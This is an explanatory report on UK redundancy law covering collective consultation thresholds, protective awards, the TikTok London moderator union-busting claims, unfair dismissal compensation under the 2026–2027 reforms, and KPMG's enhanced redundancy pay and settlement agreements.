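Companies often cut jobs in several rounds, and a round of 15 followed by a round of 10 would take the total past 20. The employment tribunal in the Micro Focus case thought that an employer had to count earlier redundancies as well as proposed ones. On that view, an employer that proposed a further 10 redundancies within 90 days should consult both groups as far as possible. The tribunal relied on *Marclean*, a decision of the EU's Court of Justice.

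In December 2025 the appeal tribunal ruled that this was a mistake. It said *Marclean* concerned the directive's definition of "collective redundancies", not when an employer is contemplating them. In any case, "proposing" in section 188 could not mean what the lower tribunal had taken it to mean. So if an employer had no duty to consult when it proposed one round of cuts, a later round does not create that duty retrospectively.

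An employer still can't avoid consultation by dividing up a plan it already has. If it knew in February that it wanted 25 redundancies by April, it was proposing 25 in February, whatever it told staff. The appeal tribunal also confirmed that the redundancies don't have to come from one proposal by one department. Two departments that each plan 12 redundancies can therefore take their employer over the threshold without realising it. The position is less clear if the first 15 people are still at risk when the employer proposes the next 10, because it may then be proposing all 25 at once.

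The ruling binds employment tribunals unless a higher court overturns it. Anyone whose claim depends on it should check for a later Court of Appeal decision.

### The protective award

A protective award is pay for a "protected period", whose length depends on how seriously the employer breached section 188. The maximum doubled from 90 days on 6 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026). The law firm Stevens & Bolton describes the new maximum as 180 days' uncapped pay for each affected employee, so the £751 weekly limit does not apply.

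For the 34-year-old on £90,000, the new maximum is about £44,400, up from about £22,200 and nearly ten times her £4,506 of statutory redundancy pay. If all 120 people in the London example earned the same salary and received the full award, their employer would pay about £5.3 million, compared with £2.7 million under the old limit.

The government describes the award as a penalty meant to reduce any financial benefit from ignoring the rules. Keeping 120 people on £90,000 salaries for 45 days costs about £1.3 million, so some employers might have thought it worth skipping consultation and risking a claim that employees might never bring. The higher maximum makes that risk less worthwhile.

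Tribunals can award less than the maximum. In the Micro Focus case, the tribunal ordered the full 90 days because it found no circumstances that justified a shorter period. The company had produced no evidence that it genuinely and reasonably believed it was below the threshold. The appeal tribunal accepted this approach to the length of the award, but its ruling on how to count redundancies undermined the finding that the company had to consult at all. An employer that started consultation a week late but then took it seriously would have a much better case for a shorter period.

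A tribunal can also adjust the award by up to 25% if either side unreasonably fails to follow a relevant statutory code of practice. The government plans a new code on collective redundancies.

For redundancies that an employer first proposed after 6 April 2026, the maximum protective award is 180 days' pay. If the redundancy process was already under way on that date, the limit depends on the transitional provisions in the regulations that introduced the increase. Henderson discusses these regulations in *ERA 2025 commencement regulations equality action plans pay gap reporting*. Employees in this position should ask Acas or a lawyer before assuming that the 180-day limit applies.

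Who can bring the claim depends on what went wrong. If the employer recognised a union and failed to consult it properly, only the union can bring the claim. Elected representatives can bring claims about failures that concern them. Employees can bring a claim themselves if the employer mishandled the election of representatives, or if there were no representatives to consult.

Under the Act, claimants have three months from the last dismissal to claim, with extra time for early conciliation. The longer general limit for tribunal claims was due to start on 1 October 2026, according to Blake Morgan's *Employment Rights Act 2025 timeline updated and trade union consultation outcomes published*, but claimants are safer keeping to the three-month deadline here too.

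If the employer doesn't pay a protective award, each employee has to bring a further claim, normally within three months of the last day for which pay is due. An employee who unreasonably refuses suitable alternative work can lose pay for the time they would have spent in it. If the employer is insolvent, the state treats the award as unpaid wages, so the £6,008 maximum applies to the award and any other unpaid wages combined.

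### The organisation-wide trigger planned for 2027

The Employment Rights Act 2025 will partly close the gap in protection that affected the Woolworths staff. Under section 29, *Collective redundancy*, an employer will have to consult if it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment, as now, or a higher "threshold number" across all its establishments within 90 days. Bowery points out in *ERA reforms in depth* that the reforms raised the penalty for failing to consult before they widened the duty itself.

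Ministers will set the number in regulations, and can't go below 20. They consulted on it from 26 February to 21 May 2026. Their preferred option was a single number between 250 and 1,000. The alternative was a set of tiers based on how many people the employer has in Great Britain:

- 250 redundancies for employers with up to 2,499 employees.
- 500 redundancies for employers with 2,500 to 9,999 employees.
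- 750 redundancies for employers with 10,000 or more.

Any of these would trigger the 45-day minimum, because the total would always be above 100. The employer could consult representatives at different sites separately and would not have to reach the same agreement with all of them.

The government published estimates for the different options, and warned that the numbers of extra consultations may be too high.

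| Threshold | Employers in scope | Employees in scope | Extra consultations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9,000 | 15.9 million | 97 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 14.7 million | 41 |
| 750 | 3,000 | 13.8 million | 27 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13.1 million | 19 |
| Tiers | 9,000 | 15.9 million | 38 |

The number of employees in scope overstates the reform's size because it includes everyone who works for an employer with several sites and enough staff to reach the threshold, most of whom will never be part of such a large redundancy exercise. The number of extra consultations, in the last column, is a better guide. Raising the threshold from 250 to 1,000 removes about a sixth of the employees in scope but four-fifths of the extra consultations.

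Employees' strongest argument for a low threshold is that their rights shouldn't depend on how their employer spreads its staff across offices. Even with a threshold of 250, a company could cut 19 jobs at each of 13 offices, 247 in all, without having to consult collectively. A software firm with 200 people in small offices could close completely without reaching the threshold. The government estimates that up to 2.1 million people at small sites could gain protection for the first time, but 28% of them, or nearly 600,000, work for organisations with fewer than 250 employees.

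Large employers have reasons to want a higher threshold. A supermarket chain or a bank may make a few redundancies somewhere in the country every week, so with a low threshold it could be consulting almost constantly. It would also need a central record of proposals that local managers currently handle on their own. The government accepted the concern about constant consultation but defended the minimum of 250, arguing that 76% of organisations with between 20 and 250 employees have only one site, where the existing rule already protects staff.

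Tiers would fit the threshold to the employer's size but also create arbitrary differences. An employer with 2,499 staff would have to consult if it planned 250 redundancies, while one with 2,500 could make 499 redundancies without consulting. Employers would have to count their staff every 5 April and use that figure for the following year. The UK government thought the tiers might give too little protection to people at the largest companies, where it expects the reform to have the most effect.

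Ministers also rejected a threshold based on a percentage of the workforce. With a 10% threshold, an employer of 50,000 people could make 4,999 redundancies before the new trigger applied. Employees and unions would also struggle to tell when their employer had reached the threshold unless they knew exactly how many people it employed.

A fixed number is easier for employees to check, but they would still need to know about cuts at other sites. Section 29 refers to "an employer", so the new total will probably be counted separately for each company, as in the Micro Focus ruling. If so, a group that employs its UK staff through several subsidiaries could stay below the threshold in each of them.

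The government has set a start date for the new collective redundancy threshold but does not appear to have chosen the number. On 22 October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) added more detail on the dates for measures due in 2027. The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026), a November summary of that update, lists the threshold change under April 2027 but gives no figure. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations before the new threshold can apply. Until then, employers only have to count redundancies one establishment at a time.

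## TikTok: London moderators and the claims open to dismissed staff

On 22 August 2025, TikTok told its trust and safety staff in London that it planned to cut hundreds of their jobs. Many were content moderators, who remove violent, sexual or illegal videos. They were a week away from a vote on union recognition, which would have let a union negotiate with TikTok on their behalf. Around 400 London moderators lost their jobs late that year, according to the law firm Collyer Bristow in *Redundancies, AI and unionisation* (2026). A few former employees have brought tribunal claims alleging that TikTok dismissed them because of the union, which the company denies.

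### From the announcement to the tribunal

The union was United Tech and Allied Workers, a branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU). Voting was due to begin on 29 August, according to CWU's *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies “Union Busting” And “Putting Millions At Risk”* (2025), a statement issued on the day of the announcement. Staff had complained about stress, unclear pay scales, the office attendance policy and the quality of AI moderation.

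The vote did not go ahead as planned. John Chadfield, the union's national officer for tech, said in September that TikTok had "pulled the ballot", as Carroll (2025) reported in *'We wouldn't let our children on the app'*. TikTok replied that it had been talking to the union voluntarily and had offered to continue once collective consultation was over.

A separate dispute began that month involving the content quality analysts, who checked the work of moderators overseas. TikTok was replacing their team with a new one and told them to apply for jobs in it. None of the union members who applied got one, according to *UK TikTok hit with second union-busting lawsuit in two months* by Foxglove, a non-profit that supports tech workers in legal cases, including this one. Foxglove says the 11 analysts left without a job were all union members, and that TikTok confirmed their redundancies on 1 December.

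Later in December, two moderators sent TikTok a legal letter and gave it a month to respond. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reported on 19 January that former workers had taken their case to a tribunal. Four of the quality analysts brought the second claim in early 2026.

Collyer Bristow described the claims as undecided in May 2026. The dismissed workers were still pursuing them on 12 November, when Elton (2026) wrote *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, and no tribunal appears to have published a ruling since. Dismissal cases can take a long time. In one that did not involve redundancies, the games company Rockstar fired 31 union members in October 2025, and the tribunal was still deciding in June 2026 which allegations could go to trial, according to PC Gamer's *Rockstar faces legal setback*.

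### TikTok's reasons and the workers' allegations

TikTok says the cuts were part of a global reorganisation, begun in 2024, to concentrate moderation in fewer places and use more technology. In a letter to MPs dated 7 November 2025, it argued that AI, outside contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that the company had not shared the data or risk assessment behind this claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

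TikTok's other cuts support its account. In October 2024, ten months before the planned vote, it announced 106 redundancies in its London moderation team, alongside cuts in Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland and Malaysia (Smythe, 2024, *Inside TikTok’s Mass Sacking*). The company said then that automated systems removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. According to Elton, its figure for the second quarter of 2026 was over 97% of removed videos. These percentages leave out harmful videos that stayed up, so they are poor evidence that AI can do a moderator's job, but they suggest that TikTok relies on it more.

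The workers' best evidence is the timing. A global plan explains why TikTok wanted to cut jobs in London, but not why it had to announce the cuts a week before the vote. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* adds that the company had promised in June to expand its UK workforce by more than 500 jobs. However, the passage Foxglove quotes is about TikTok's whole UK workforce, with no indication that any of the new jobs were for moderators. Foxglove also cites internal documents from May, in which TikTok planned to keep human moderators in London until at least the end of 2025. Most of the moderators left around then, so the documents are weaker evidence against TikTok than they first appear.

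Workers also accuse TikTok of sending their jobs abroad. Wootton-Cane, in *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, reports seeing internal advertisements for moderators in Morocco. TikTok called the workers' claims "baseless" and said it continued to have trust and safety roles in various locations. Even if TikTok did move the work, that would not make the redundancies false, because the legal definition covers a reduced need for employees in the place where they worked. It makes little difference whether software or a contractor abroad took over. The moderators need to show that the union was the real reason for the dismissals.

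### What TikTok offered

The terms TikTok offered the London moderators in 2025 do not appear to be public. In the 2024 round, staff told Smythe that their package was below the industry standard and left out performance bonuses, which were a large part of their pay. Some earned only £24,000 a year. Staff had also heard rumours of better terms in Amsterdam. TikTok called the workers' claims "highly inaccurate and misleading" but gave no figures.

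More is known about Dublin, where TikTok put 667 jobs at risk in July 2026 and proposed 321 new ones. It offered some employees one month's pay for each year of service plus one extra month, according to The Irish Times (2026). In return, they had to give up any claims against the company and agree not to make data protection requests or complaints about its handling of their personal data.

Under the Dublin formula, a London moderator earning £24,000 with three years' service would get £8,000. Her British statutory redundancy pay would be about £1,385 if she was between 22 and 40 throughout. The 34-year-old on £90,000 would get £52,500 under the formula, compared with £4,506 in statutory pay. TikTok has no obligation to use the same formula in both countries, but employees negotiating in London can reasonably ask why their redundancy pay is lower.

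### When a genuine redundancy is still unfair

An employee with two years' service can claim unfair dismissal even if her employer did need fewer people. Under section 98 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, the employer must show that redundancy was the reason for the dismissal. The tribunal then decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing her for that reason. It will accept any decision that a reasonable employer could have made, even if it would have chosen someone else to dismiss.

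It is therefore hard to win by arguing that the company could have afforded to keep everyone, or that its AI system is not good enough. Employees usually do better by examining how the employer chose them for redundancy.

The first thing to check is the pool, the group of employees from which the employer selects people for redundancy. If a company needs five fewer Android developers and its developers move freely between three apps, it would struggle to defend a pool of only those currently working on the least popular app. Tribunals give an employer a lot of freedom in choosing the pool, provided the employer has thought about the choice. The TikTok moderators would have little basis for challenging the pool, because the company planned to end all moderation in London.

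The selection criteria should be things the employer can check against records, such as qualifications or past appraisals, and managers should apply them consistently. Employees can easily challenge a score for "attitude" that one manager gave from memory. In Dublin, a TikTok employee told The Irish Times that the company had tested some staff on policies unrelated to their daily work. A British employer would need a good reason for doing this.

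Employers have more freedom when they interview people for a genuinely new job than when they score them for an existing one. Foxglove says the new jobs were almost identical to the quality analysts' old ones except for an "AI Element", and that the analysts already used TikTok's AI tools regularly. If a tribunal agrees, it may treat the recruitment exercise as a way of choosing whom to dismiss and examine it more strictly.

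Individual consultation has to happen while it can still affect the result. The employee should be able to see her scores, correct mistakes and suggest alternatives to dismissal. But an employer can sometimes repair a flaw in the consultation on appeal. In *ADP RPO UK Ltd v Haycocks* (2024), the Court of Appeal restored a finding of fair dismissal even though the employee had not seen his scores until he appealed internally.

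The employer must also make a reasonable search for other work for the employee before the job ends. It doesn't have to create a vacancy, but it should tell employees at risk about existing ones and give them enough detail to decide whether to apply. A large tech group that dismisses a data analyst while advertising for data analysts in the same building will struggle to show that it made a reasonable search.

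An employee who wins on one of these points may still receive little money. If the employer would probably have dismissed her after a fair process too, the tribunal can reduce her compensation. James Mildenhall, in the Micro Focus case, had a 65% chance of keeping his job, so he could expect an award of about 65% of his losses. Someone with the lowest score in a large pool might get only a few weeks' pay, for the extra time that proper consultation would have taken.

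### Dismissal for union activity

Under section 152 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, a dismissal is automatically unfair if the main reason is that the employee belonged to an independent union or took part in its activities at an appropriate time. Section 153 applies the same rule to genuine redundancies in which the employer selected someone for that reason and kept others in similar positions. Employees can bring either claim regardless of how long they have worked for the employer.

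Collyer Bristow warns employers about dismissals where union activity "forms part of the reason", but a dismissal is automatically unfair on that ground only if union activity was the sole or principal reason. An employer that had already decided to close a team could still defeat the claim, even if it was glad to be rid of the union. Tribunals rarely see written evidence of the motive, so they usually infer it from the timing, internal messages and whether the employer's explanation has changed. An employee who has not yet qualified for ordinary unfair dismissal must prove the reason herself.

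The moderators also allege unlawful detriment, meaning bad treatment by an employer, short of dismissal, to deter or punish union activity. According to Foxglove, they want a declaration that TikTok acted unlawfully both in putting them at risk of redundancy and in dismissing them. The two allegations concern different events, so one could succeed without the other. Compensation for detriment can include injury to feelings, which an unfair dismissal award can't.

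TikTok cut the London moderation jobs of union members and non-members alike, which is a difficulty for the first claim but much less of one for the second. In *Carrington v Therm-A-Stor* (1983), a company responded to a request for union recognition by dismissing 20 workers, whom supervisors chose without regard to union membership. The Court of Appeal held that the dismissals were not automatically unfair, because the company was reacting to the union's request and not to anything the individual workers had done. Parliament later protected employees who campaign for recognition or vote on it under the statutory procedure. TikTok's statement that its talks with the union were voluntary could therefore matter, depending on the legal basis for the planned vote.

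The quality analysts have a more conventional case. They say TikTok chose between individuals on the basis of union membership. They were not in the group that would have voted in August, but Foxglove says they supported the campaign openly, wearing union merchandise in the office and using union banners as their profile pictures. TikTok could rebut this with interview notes and scores showing that the successful applicants were better. If it has no such records, or if managers wrote them afterwards, TikTok will find the pattern harder to explain.

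An employee who says she was dismissed mainly for union membership or activities can also ask for interim relief. If the tribunal thinks her claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the full hearing. She has only seven days after her job ends to apply, and she needs a signed certificate from a union official.

### Discrimination in selection

A redundant employee can also bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, regardless of her length of service, if the employer selected her because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability.

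Discrimination is often indirect, meaning that a rule is the same for everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer that scores people on attendance may penalise a disabled employee for absences caused by her condition. One that rewards people for coming to the office late in the evening may disadvantage women, who are more likely to have childcare responsibilities. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but saving money alone is not usually enough.

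Software that measures activity creates a similar risk. TikTok moderators told Wootton-Cane that a "utilisation rate" penalised them if they did not move the mouse or interact with the screen within fixed times, and that the resulting grades affected their bonuses. No report suggests that TikTok used these grades to choose people for redundancy. If a company did, someone who needed regular breaks because of migraines, for example, would probably score lower, and the company might have to adjust their score.

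Compensation for discrimination has no upper limit and can include an award for injury to feelings. An employee can claim for both discrimination and unfair dismissal but won't receive compensation for the same lost wages twice.

### What an unfair dismissal claim is worth

Compensation for unfair dismissal has two main parts, a basic award and a compensatory award. The basic award uses almost the same formula as statutory redundancy pay, including the £751 weekly limit. Tribunals deduct redundancy pay from the basic award, so an employee who has received full statutory redundancy pay usually gets no basic award. For the 34-year-old, £4,506 of redundancy pay would reduce the £4,506 basic award to zero.

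The minimum basic award in union cases rose from £8,763 to £9,157 on 6 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood in *New compensation limits from 6 April 2026* (2026). If the 34-year-old's employer had chosen her for a genuine redundancy because of her union membership, she would get £4,651 on top of her redundancy pay. If the tribunal found there was no redundancy, it might not deduct her redundancy pay from the basic award, though it could take it into account in the compensatory award.

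The compensatory award covers the pay an employee loses until she finds a similar job, plus the pension contributions, bonuses and other benefits she would have received. She must look for work, and the tribunal deducts what she earns or could reasonably have earned. It also deducts any enhanced redundancy pay above the basic award.

For dismissals between 6 April and 31 December 2026, the compensatory award is capped at £123,543 or 52 weeks' gross pay, whichever is lower. The 34-year-old's limit is therefore £90,000, and a moderator on £24,000 could get no more than £24,000. The TikTok dismissals took place before April 2026, so their cap is £118,223 or 52 weeks' gross pay, whichever is lower.

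Collyer Bristow says compensation for union-related dismissals is uncapped. That looks wrong for dismissals before 2027. Section 124 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 sets the limit, with exceptions for whistleblowing and some health and safety cases but not for union activity.

The moderators have also asked for their jobs back. Tribunals can order this but rarely do, and TikTok could argue that re-employing them is no longer practicable because the London jobs have gone. An employer that disobeys an order without a good reason must pay an additional award of 26 to 52 weeks' pay, subject to the weekly limit. For dismissals in 2026 on or after 6 April, that is between £19,526 and £39,052.

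### Longer deadlines from October 2026

The time limit for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six on 1 October 2026, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), which reproduces a circular from the union's head of legal services. Blake Morgan's account of the updated reform timeline gives the same date. The longer limit applies only to claims about events on or after that date.

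| Job ended | Last day to contact Acas |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2026 | 29 December 2026 |
| 1 October 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| 21 December 2026 | 20 June 2027 |

Contacting Acas for early conciliation pauses the time limit only if the employee does so before it expires. For an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, time runs from the end of the job, not from the announcement or the first consultation meeting. For a detriment claim, it runs from the employer's act, which may have happened months before the employee left. An employee bringing both claims should work from the earlier date.

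The change does not help the TikTok moderators who lost their jobs in December 2025 and took no steps towards a claim. Their three-month time limit ended in early 2026, and a tribunal can accept a late unfair dismissal claim only if it was not reasonably practicable to bring it in time.

### The January 2027 reforms

On 1 January 2027, the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal falls to six months and the limit on the compensatory award ends. In March, Stephenson Harwood still called the limit's removal "anticipated", but in September IBTimes UK's *UK Companies Face New Limits on Layoffs* (2026) reported that the reforms would remove it. The October circular from CWU Eastern No5 Branch gives the date as 1 January and says section 124 will be repealed.

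The new rules apply to dismissals from that date. As with redundancy pay, the date that counts is normally the day notice ends, so the length of notice could decide which rules apply. In the earlier example of 120 London redundancies, the 34-year-old would leave on 21 December 2026 if she had six weeks' notice, and the old limit would apply. With three months' notice, she would leave on 9 February 2027 and there would be no limit. Anyone whose notice runs across the new year should check the transitional provisions before signing anything.

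Her take-home pay is about £62,800 a year at current English tax rates. The table shows how much of it she could recover if she won in full, depending on how long she was out of work after her notice ended. The figures leave out pension contributions, benefits, enhanced redundancy pay and any adjustment for tax on the award.

| Time out of work | Pay lost | Award if she leaves on 21 December 2026 | Award if she leaves on 9 February 2027 |
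|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | £20,900 | £20,900 | £20,900 |
| 12 months | £62,800 | £62,800 | £62,800 |
| 24 months | £125,500 | £90,000 | £125,500 |

Her £90,000 maximum therefore no longer applies, but the change makes a difference only if she loses more than about 17 months' take-home pay. It matters more to people who struggle to find comparable work, or who lose large bonuses or shares that were about to vest. They will still have to prove those losses.

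The shorter qualifying period will affect more people. An engineer who joined on 1 July 2026 and loses her job in mid-January 2027 will be able to challenge an unfair selection. Under the old rules, she would have needed to stay employed until the summer of 2028. A 30-year-old colleague with 18 months' service who won such a claim would receive a basic award of one week's pay, up to £751 at the current limit, with no statutory redundancy payment to deduct from it.

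## KPMG: enhanced pay and the agreements that go with it

In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG UK proposed cutting about 200 jobs in its data and technology division. It had already made hundreds of people redundant that year, paying them more than the legal minimum. In October, it was reported to be planning to offer £100 vouchers to redundant workers who gave up certain legal rights. Employers commonly pay extra in return for a promise not to sue, so an employee offered such a deal has to work out how much of the money she would receive without making that promise.

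### The September plan

The 200 jobs amount to about 4% of KPMG's permanent advisory workforce, which includes AI and cyber security specialists (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *KPMG wields axe again with 200 tech and cyber roles*). Some of the people affected work on AI (The Irish Times, 2026, *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI*), and the cuts would reach every pay grade (Business Matters, *KPMG to cut 200 UK advisory roles as too few consultants quit*, 2026).

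KPMG gave two reasons, a changing market and "low levels of attrition", meaning too few people were resigning. *Revealed* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that 15% to 20% of staff in this industry normally quit each year. At that rate, an advisory workforce of about 5,000 would lose 750 to 1,000 people a year without any redundancies.

A shortage of resignations does not by itself make anyone redundant in the legal sense. KPMG must also need fewer people to do the work. Its advisory revenue fell by 3% in its last financial year, which suggests that it does. KPMG also said it wanted "the right skills in place", but that explanation would be weaker if it hired new people to do much the same work.

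According to press reports in mid-September, staff were expected to leave in October. For any dismissal to take effect that month, KPMG had to begin collective consultation by 16 September if it proposed 100 or more of these redundancies at one establishment, or by 1 October if it proposed 20 to 99. Consultation was already under way on 16 September, so an October exit was possible in either case, but people with three months' notice could leave that early only if they took pay instead of working their notice.

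KPMG had made two other rounds of cuts in 2026. In March it put nearly 600 audit staff at risk and expected up to 440 to leave, according to Bloomberg's *KPMG Set to Shed Hundreds of Auditors as Attrition Remains Low* (2026), and planned to cut about 120 advisory jobs. In July it proposed cutting a tenth of its corporate services division, including some technology staff. Human Resources Director's *Low attrition levels at KPMG UK put roles at risk* (2026) reported that the firm had about 15,800 UK staff in September, down from 16,600 a year earlier.

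### What KPMG paid in the March round

Ward-Brennan saw an internal memo with the terms for staff laid off in the March round. KPMG promised everyone at least eight weeks' basic salary, including any statutory redundancy pay. It used actual weekly pay instead of the £751 limit and dropped the two-year service requirement. Staff also received pay in lieu of notice or spent their notice at home where applicable, but they could not get a full-year bonus for 2026.

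The 34-year-old on £90,000 with six years' service would have received £13,846 on these terms. The statutory formula without the weekly limit would give her six weeks' pay, or £10,385, so the eight-week minimum would apply. Since £4,506 of the total is statutory redundancy pay, the enhancement is worth £9,340.

A colleague on the same salary who joined a year ago would also get £13,846, even though she has no right to statutory redundancy pay. If KPMG otherwise followed the statutory formula, everyone between 22 and 40 with up to eight years' service would get the same eight weeks. This probably explains a complaint from longer-serving employees, reported in Scottish Financial News' *Big Four firms offer enhanced redundancy packages amid cost-cutting drive* (2026), that the terms did not reward their service and that junior colleagues were getting comparable packages.

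KPMG said it had improved its offer after consulting the affected staff. Consultation therefore appears to have raised redundancy pay in this case, although the size of the increase is not clear from KPMG's statement.

The memo covered only the March round. People in the data and technology division could reasonably ask for the same terms in September, but KPMG did not automatically owe them those terms.

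### How a settlement agreement becomes binding

Employers usually offer enhanced redundancy pay on condition that the employee signs a settlement agreement, a contract giving up legal claims. Clare Brennan, a partner at a London law firm, described the higher payment as the incentive to accept, according to Hunters Law's *Clare Brennan discusses redundancy and settlement agreements with City AM* (2026). In return, the employer can be certain that the employee will not bring a tribunal claim months later.

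People cannot sign away employment rights as freely as they can settle an ordinary debt. Section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term void if it stops someone from bringing a tribunal claim under the Act, unless an exception applies. A settlement agreement falls within an exception if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is in writing.
- It relates to the particular claims the employee is giving up.
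- She has had advice from an independent adviser on what the agreement means, and especially on how it affects her ability to go to a tribunal.
- The adviser has insurance or a professional indemnity covering the risk of bad advice.
- The agreement names the adviser.
- It states that it meets the legal conditions for settlement agreements.

The Equality Act 2010 has similar conditions for discrimination claims. The adviser can be a solicitor or barrister, or a union official or advice worker whom their organisation has certified as competent to give this advice. A lawyer who acts for the employer in the same matter does not qualify. The law does not require employers to contribute to the employee's legal fees, but they usually do, because the waiver is not valid without the advice.

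A waiver of all claims may not cover a claim it doesn't list. In *Hinton v University of East London* (2005), a lecturer had signed an agreement in full settlement of all his claims. It listed particular claims, but not his claim that the university had treated him badly for whistleblowing. The Court of Appeal held that the general wording did not cover that claim, so he could continue with it. Modern agreements therefore contain long lists of statutes and claims, many of them irrelevant to the person signing.

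An employee can also give up claims they do not yet know about. In *Bathgate v Technip Singapore* (2023), a ship's officer took voluntary redundancy and signed an agreement. The company later decided not to make an additional payment to people aged 61 or over, which he argued was age discrimination. Scotland's highest civil court held that he had already settled the claim, because the agreement identified that type of claim and clearly covered future claims. It is therefore sensible to ask, before signing, about any payment the employer has yet to decide or calculate.

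The paperwork is simple. *What Happens Next* (2026), a guide for staff taking voluntary redundancy from an employer that used the law firm Capsticks, describes the steps. The firm sends a draft agreement, which the employee takes to her own adviser. The adviser returns the signed agreement with a certificate, and the employer then signs. A good adviser will also ask for changes before the employee signs.

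Section 111A of the Employment Rights Act 1996 normally prevents either side from referring to settlement talks in an ordinary unfair dismissal case. ACCA's *Settlement offers* presents the section as a tool for agreeing a mutually acceptable exit. The protection does not cover discrimination claims, and an employer can lose it by behaving improperly. The Acas code on settlement agreements recommends giving an employee at least ten calendar days to consider a written offer, so an employer that demands a signature by the end of the day risks losing the protection.

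A signed settlement agreement is hard to undo. *KPMG Blocks Ex-Staffer's Bid To Revive Claim In Payout Row* (Austin, March 2026) reports that a tribunal refused to reopen a former KPMG employee's case. She had withdrawn her claims before emergency tax was taken from her settlement payment, and the tribunal found that nobody had misled her. Anyone negotiating should ask how much they will receive after tax, and when, as well as the total before tax.

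### The £100 voucher

Hale (2026), in *KPMG lays off 200 workers and offers £100 voucher*, reported on 7 October that KPMG planned to offer a £100 voucher to laid-off workers who waived "appeal and claims rights". He cited earlier reports that relied on a KPMG insider. The law protects appeals to an employer differently from claims at a tribunal.

In an internal appeal, an employee asks KPMG to reconsider its decision. Section 203 does not prevent her from agreeing not to appeal, because she can still go to a tribunal. Her promise could therefore be an ordinary contract, which needs no independent adviser, and courts do not consider whether £100 is a fair price. It may still be a poor bargain for her, because an appeal is a chance to see selection scores and correct mistakes while KPMG can still change its mind. KPMG would also lose a chance to repair an unfair process, which an employer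 can sometimes do through an appeal, as happened in *Haycocks*.

A waiver of tribunal claims has to satisfy section 203 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. If KPMG had asked employees to tick a box or sign a form in return for a £100 voucher, with no independent advice, those employees could still claim unfair dismissal, though the tribunal might deduct the £100 from any compensation.

The voucher could instead have been part of a full settlement agreement, alongside a much larger redundancy payment. The waiver would then be valid if the agreement met the conditions, however small the voucher. Employers sometimes pay a small separate sum for one promise in an agreement, such as confidentiality, to show that they gave something in return. Independent legal advice normally costs well over £100, so an employer that wanted a valid waiver would probably have to spend more on the adviser than on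 the voucher.

The other route is a settlement reached through Acas conciliation, which binds both sides without independent advice, but a conciliator's job is not to approve a standard form for 200 people whose employer has already fixed the terms.

Hale's description fits both a lawful offer and an ineffective one. The voucher alone does not prove that KPMG broke the law or that £100 was all anyone received. Someone who accepted it without taking advice may still have her claims. If her job ended on 30 October 2026, she has until 29 April 2027 to contact Acas about unfair dismissal.

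### What an employee cannot sign away

Even a valid settlement agreement cannot stop an employee from making a protected disclosure, the legal term for whistleblowing that meets the statutory tests. For example, an engineer who has signed an agreement can still report a serious security failure to the appropriate regulator. An employer also cannot use an agreement to avoid paying statutory maternity pay, and employees generally cannot give up pension rights they have already built up in a workplace scheme.

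Confidentiality clauses signed on or after 1 October 2025 are also unenforceable to the extent that they try to prevent certain disclosures by victims of crime, according to Slaughter and May's *Employment Bulletin September 2025* (2025). Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, employers will be able to use clauses that silence workers about harassment or discrimination only in agreements that meet certain conditions. One proposal, discussed in the same bulletin, would let a worker withdraw within 14 days without penalty. The government recognised that this would be awkward if confidentiality were only one part of a wider settlement, and raised the possibility of letting workers waive the 14 days.

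An employer cannot withhold statutory redundancy pay, notice pay or accrued holiday pay because an employee refuses to sign an agreement. Under KPMG's March terms, only £9,340 of the 34-year-old's £13,846 would therefore depend on signing.

Whether that is a good price depends on her claims. Suppose she expects to be out of work for four months after her notice ends, which would cost her about £20,900 in take-home pay. If she has a 30% chance of winning an unfair dismissal claim, it is worth about £6,300 before legal costs, so she should probably take the money. If her chance is 60%, it is worth about £12,500, and she has a reason to ask for more. Few people can estimate their chances that precisely, but an adviser can usually tell a weak claim from a strong one.

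She should also ask whether the agreement covers a protective award. If her employer skipped collective consultation, the maximum award of about £44,400 would be worth far more than the enhancement.

### Common formulas for enhanced pay

Employers do not have to publish what they pay above the minimum. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked memos and press reports about large firms, which may be more generous than most, so it cannot show how common enhanced pay is across the UK. Which? says only that some employers offer it, either under a contractual scheme or to attract volunteers.

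Employers use a few common formulas. Some keep the statutory calculation but remove the £751 limit, while others multiply the statutory result by two or more. Others ignore age and pay a fixed number of weeks' or months' pay for each year of service. Some also add a lump sum or set a minimum, which mostly helps people who joined recently.

The table shows what the 34-year-old on £90,000 with six full years' service would receive under these designs. Each figure is before tax and includes her statutory redundancy pay.

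| Formula | Redundancy pay | Weeks of her actual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | £4,506 | 2.6 |
| Twice the statutory sum | £9,012 | 5.2 |
| Statutory formula without the weekly limit | £10,385 | 6 |
| KPMG's March 2026 terms | £13,846 | 8 |
| Two weeks' pay per year | £20,769 | 12 |
| Three weeks' pay per year | £31,154 | 18 |
| One month's pay per year | £45,000 | 26 |

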